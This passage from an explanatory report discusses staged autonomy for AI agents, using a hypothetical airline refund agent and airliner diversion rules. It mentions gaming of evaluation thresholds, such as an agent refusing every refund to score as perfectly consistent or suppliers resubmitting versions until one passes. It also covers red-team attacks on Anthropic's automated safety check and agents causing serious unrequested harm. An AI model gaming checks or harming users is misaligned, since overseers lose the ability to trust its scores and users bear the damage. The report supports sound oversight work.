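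The method works only if the system and its use stay the same, and a single mishap removes all confidence because it disproves the claim that there was no fault. Bishop and colleagues consider it suitable for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines, but for cars sold to the public only in the early period. It would not suit the refund agent, which will certainly make some mistakes. The airline can instead count the agent's failures in the ordinary way and keep each stage small enough that the airline could afford the worst result.

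A record from one stage also has limited value when the next stage involves different work. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from an earlier setting raises confidence in the new setting from 84% to only about 90%, and more of them would add very little. If the airline extends the agent from direct tickets to agency tickets, it will need a new trial with agency tickets.

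The best-known precedent for granting permission in stages is the regulation of twin-engine airliners. American rules long required them to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes for approved aircraft and airlines in 1985, and 180 minutes in 1988. The guideline for in-flight engine shutdowns was about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing the second engine during a full-length diversion is about one in 10,000 at the first rate and one in 17,000 at the second, so aircraft could fly farther from an airport without increasing the risk on each diversion.

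This worked partly because regulators could count single engine shutdowns, which are far more common than the double failures they feared. The diversion airport also made a single shutdown survivable. The airline could do the same by counting the wrong refunds that its payment program blocks, and by holding each approved refund for a day so that staff can cancel it. Regulators could also approve an aircraft before it had a service record, as they did with the Boeing 777. It entered service in 1995 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, largely because of its design and an extensive test programme. Approval on those grounds would be much harder to justify for a language model.

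### Thresholds for promotion

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot into production, much as aircraft must be certified before they enter service. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

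The second recommendation makes sense only if the reviewer catches mistakes. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and an "assistant" whose user approves every request without checking it is nearly autonomous. Before the airline accepts a lower standard for an agent that its clerks supervise, it should measure how many planted errors they catch.

A different weakness of published thresholds is that suppliers will aim for them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can game their measures without fixing the underlying failures. Several of the scores are easy to game when used alone. An agent can be perfectly consistent by refusing every refund, and perfectly calibrated by always reporting its average success rate as its confidence. An agent that is 60% accurate under both ordinary and changed conditions scores 1.0 for robustness, while one whose accuracy falls from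 90% to 81% scores only 0.9. Requiring a minimum accuracy as well as the other thresholds would stop most of these tricks.

Repeated attempts are harder to prevent. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate agent 5% of the time. A supplier that submits 20 inadequate versions, each tested on a fresh sample, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The airline can reduce this risk by counting every attempt and keeping the final test secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used secret tests to evaluate Anthropic's automated check. It shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the check, then tested the new version on others that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied.

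A threshold is still useful if passing it is necessary but not sufficient. The airline should also use runtime indicators that can trigger an agent's return to the pilot stage. These indicators should directly measure outcomes the airline cares about, such as refunds that staff have to reverse, because a supplier has few ways to improve them without improving the agent.

### How much autonomy users grant

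Experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code give it more autonomy than new users do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been keener from the start.

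It is much less clear that people give agents more autonomy because measured reliability has improved. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, although one would expect jumps when Anthropic released better models if users were responding mainly to capability. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people intervening less because the agent succeeded more often, but does not show that they did so for that reason. On Anthropic's wider platform, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are probably more likely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes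 impractical as the number of steps grows.

Convenience seems to explain at least part of the trend. According to Anthropic's figures from the summer of 2026, users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they could use their judgement when the question seemed worth their time.

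The supplier's default settings now matter as much as the user's judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an automatic result of capability. Anthropic made such a decision in August 2026, when it began running new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode" unless users had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for approval.

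Anthropic based the change on the experiment with paid testers and on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of people and projects in each group. The figures also compare two ways of checking the agent, averaged over many users, so they do not show how often it fails on a particular company's work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
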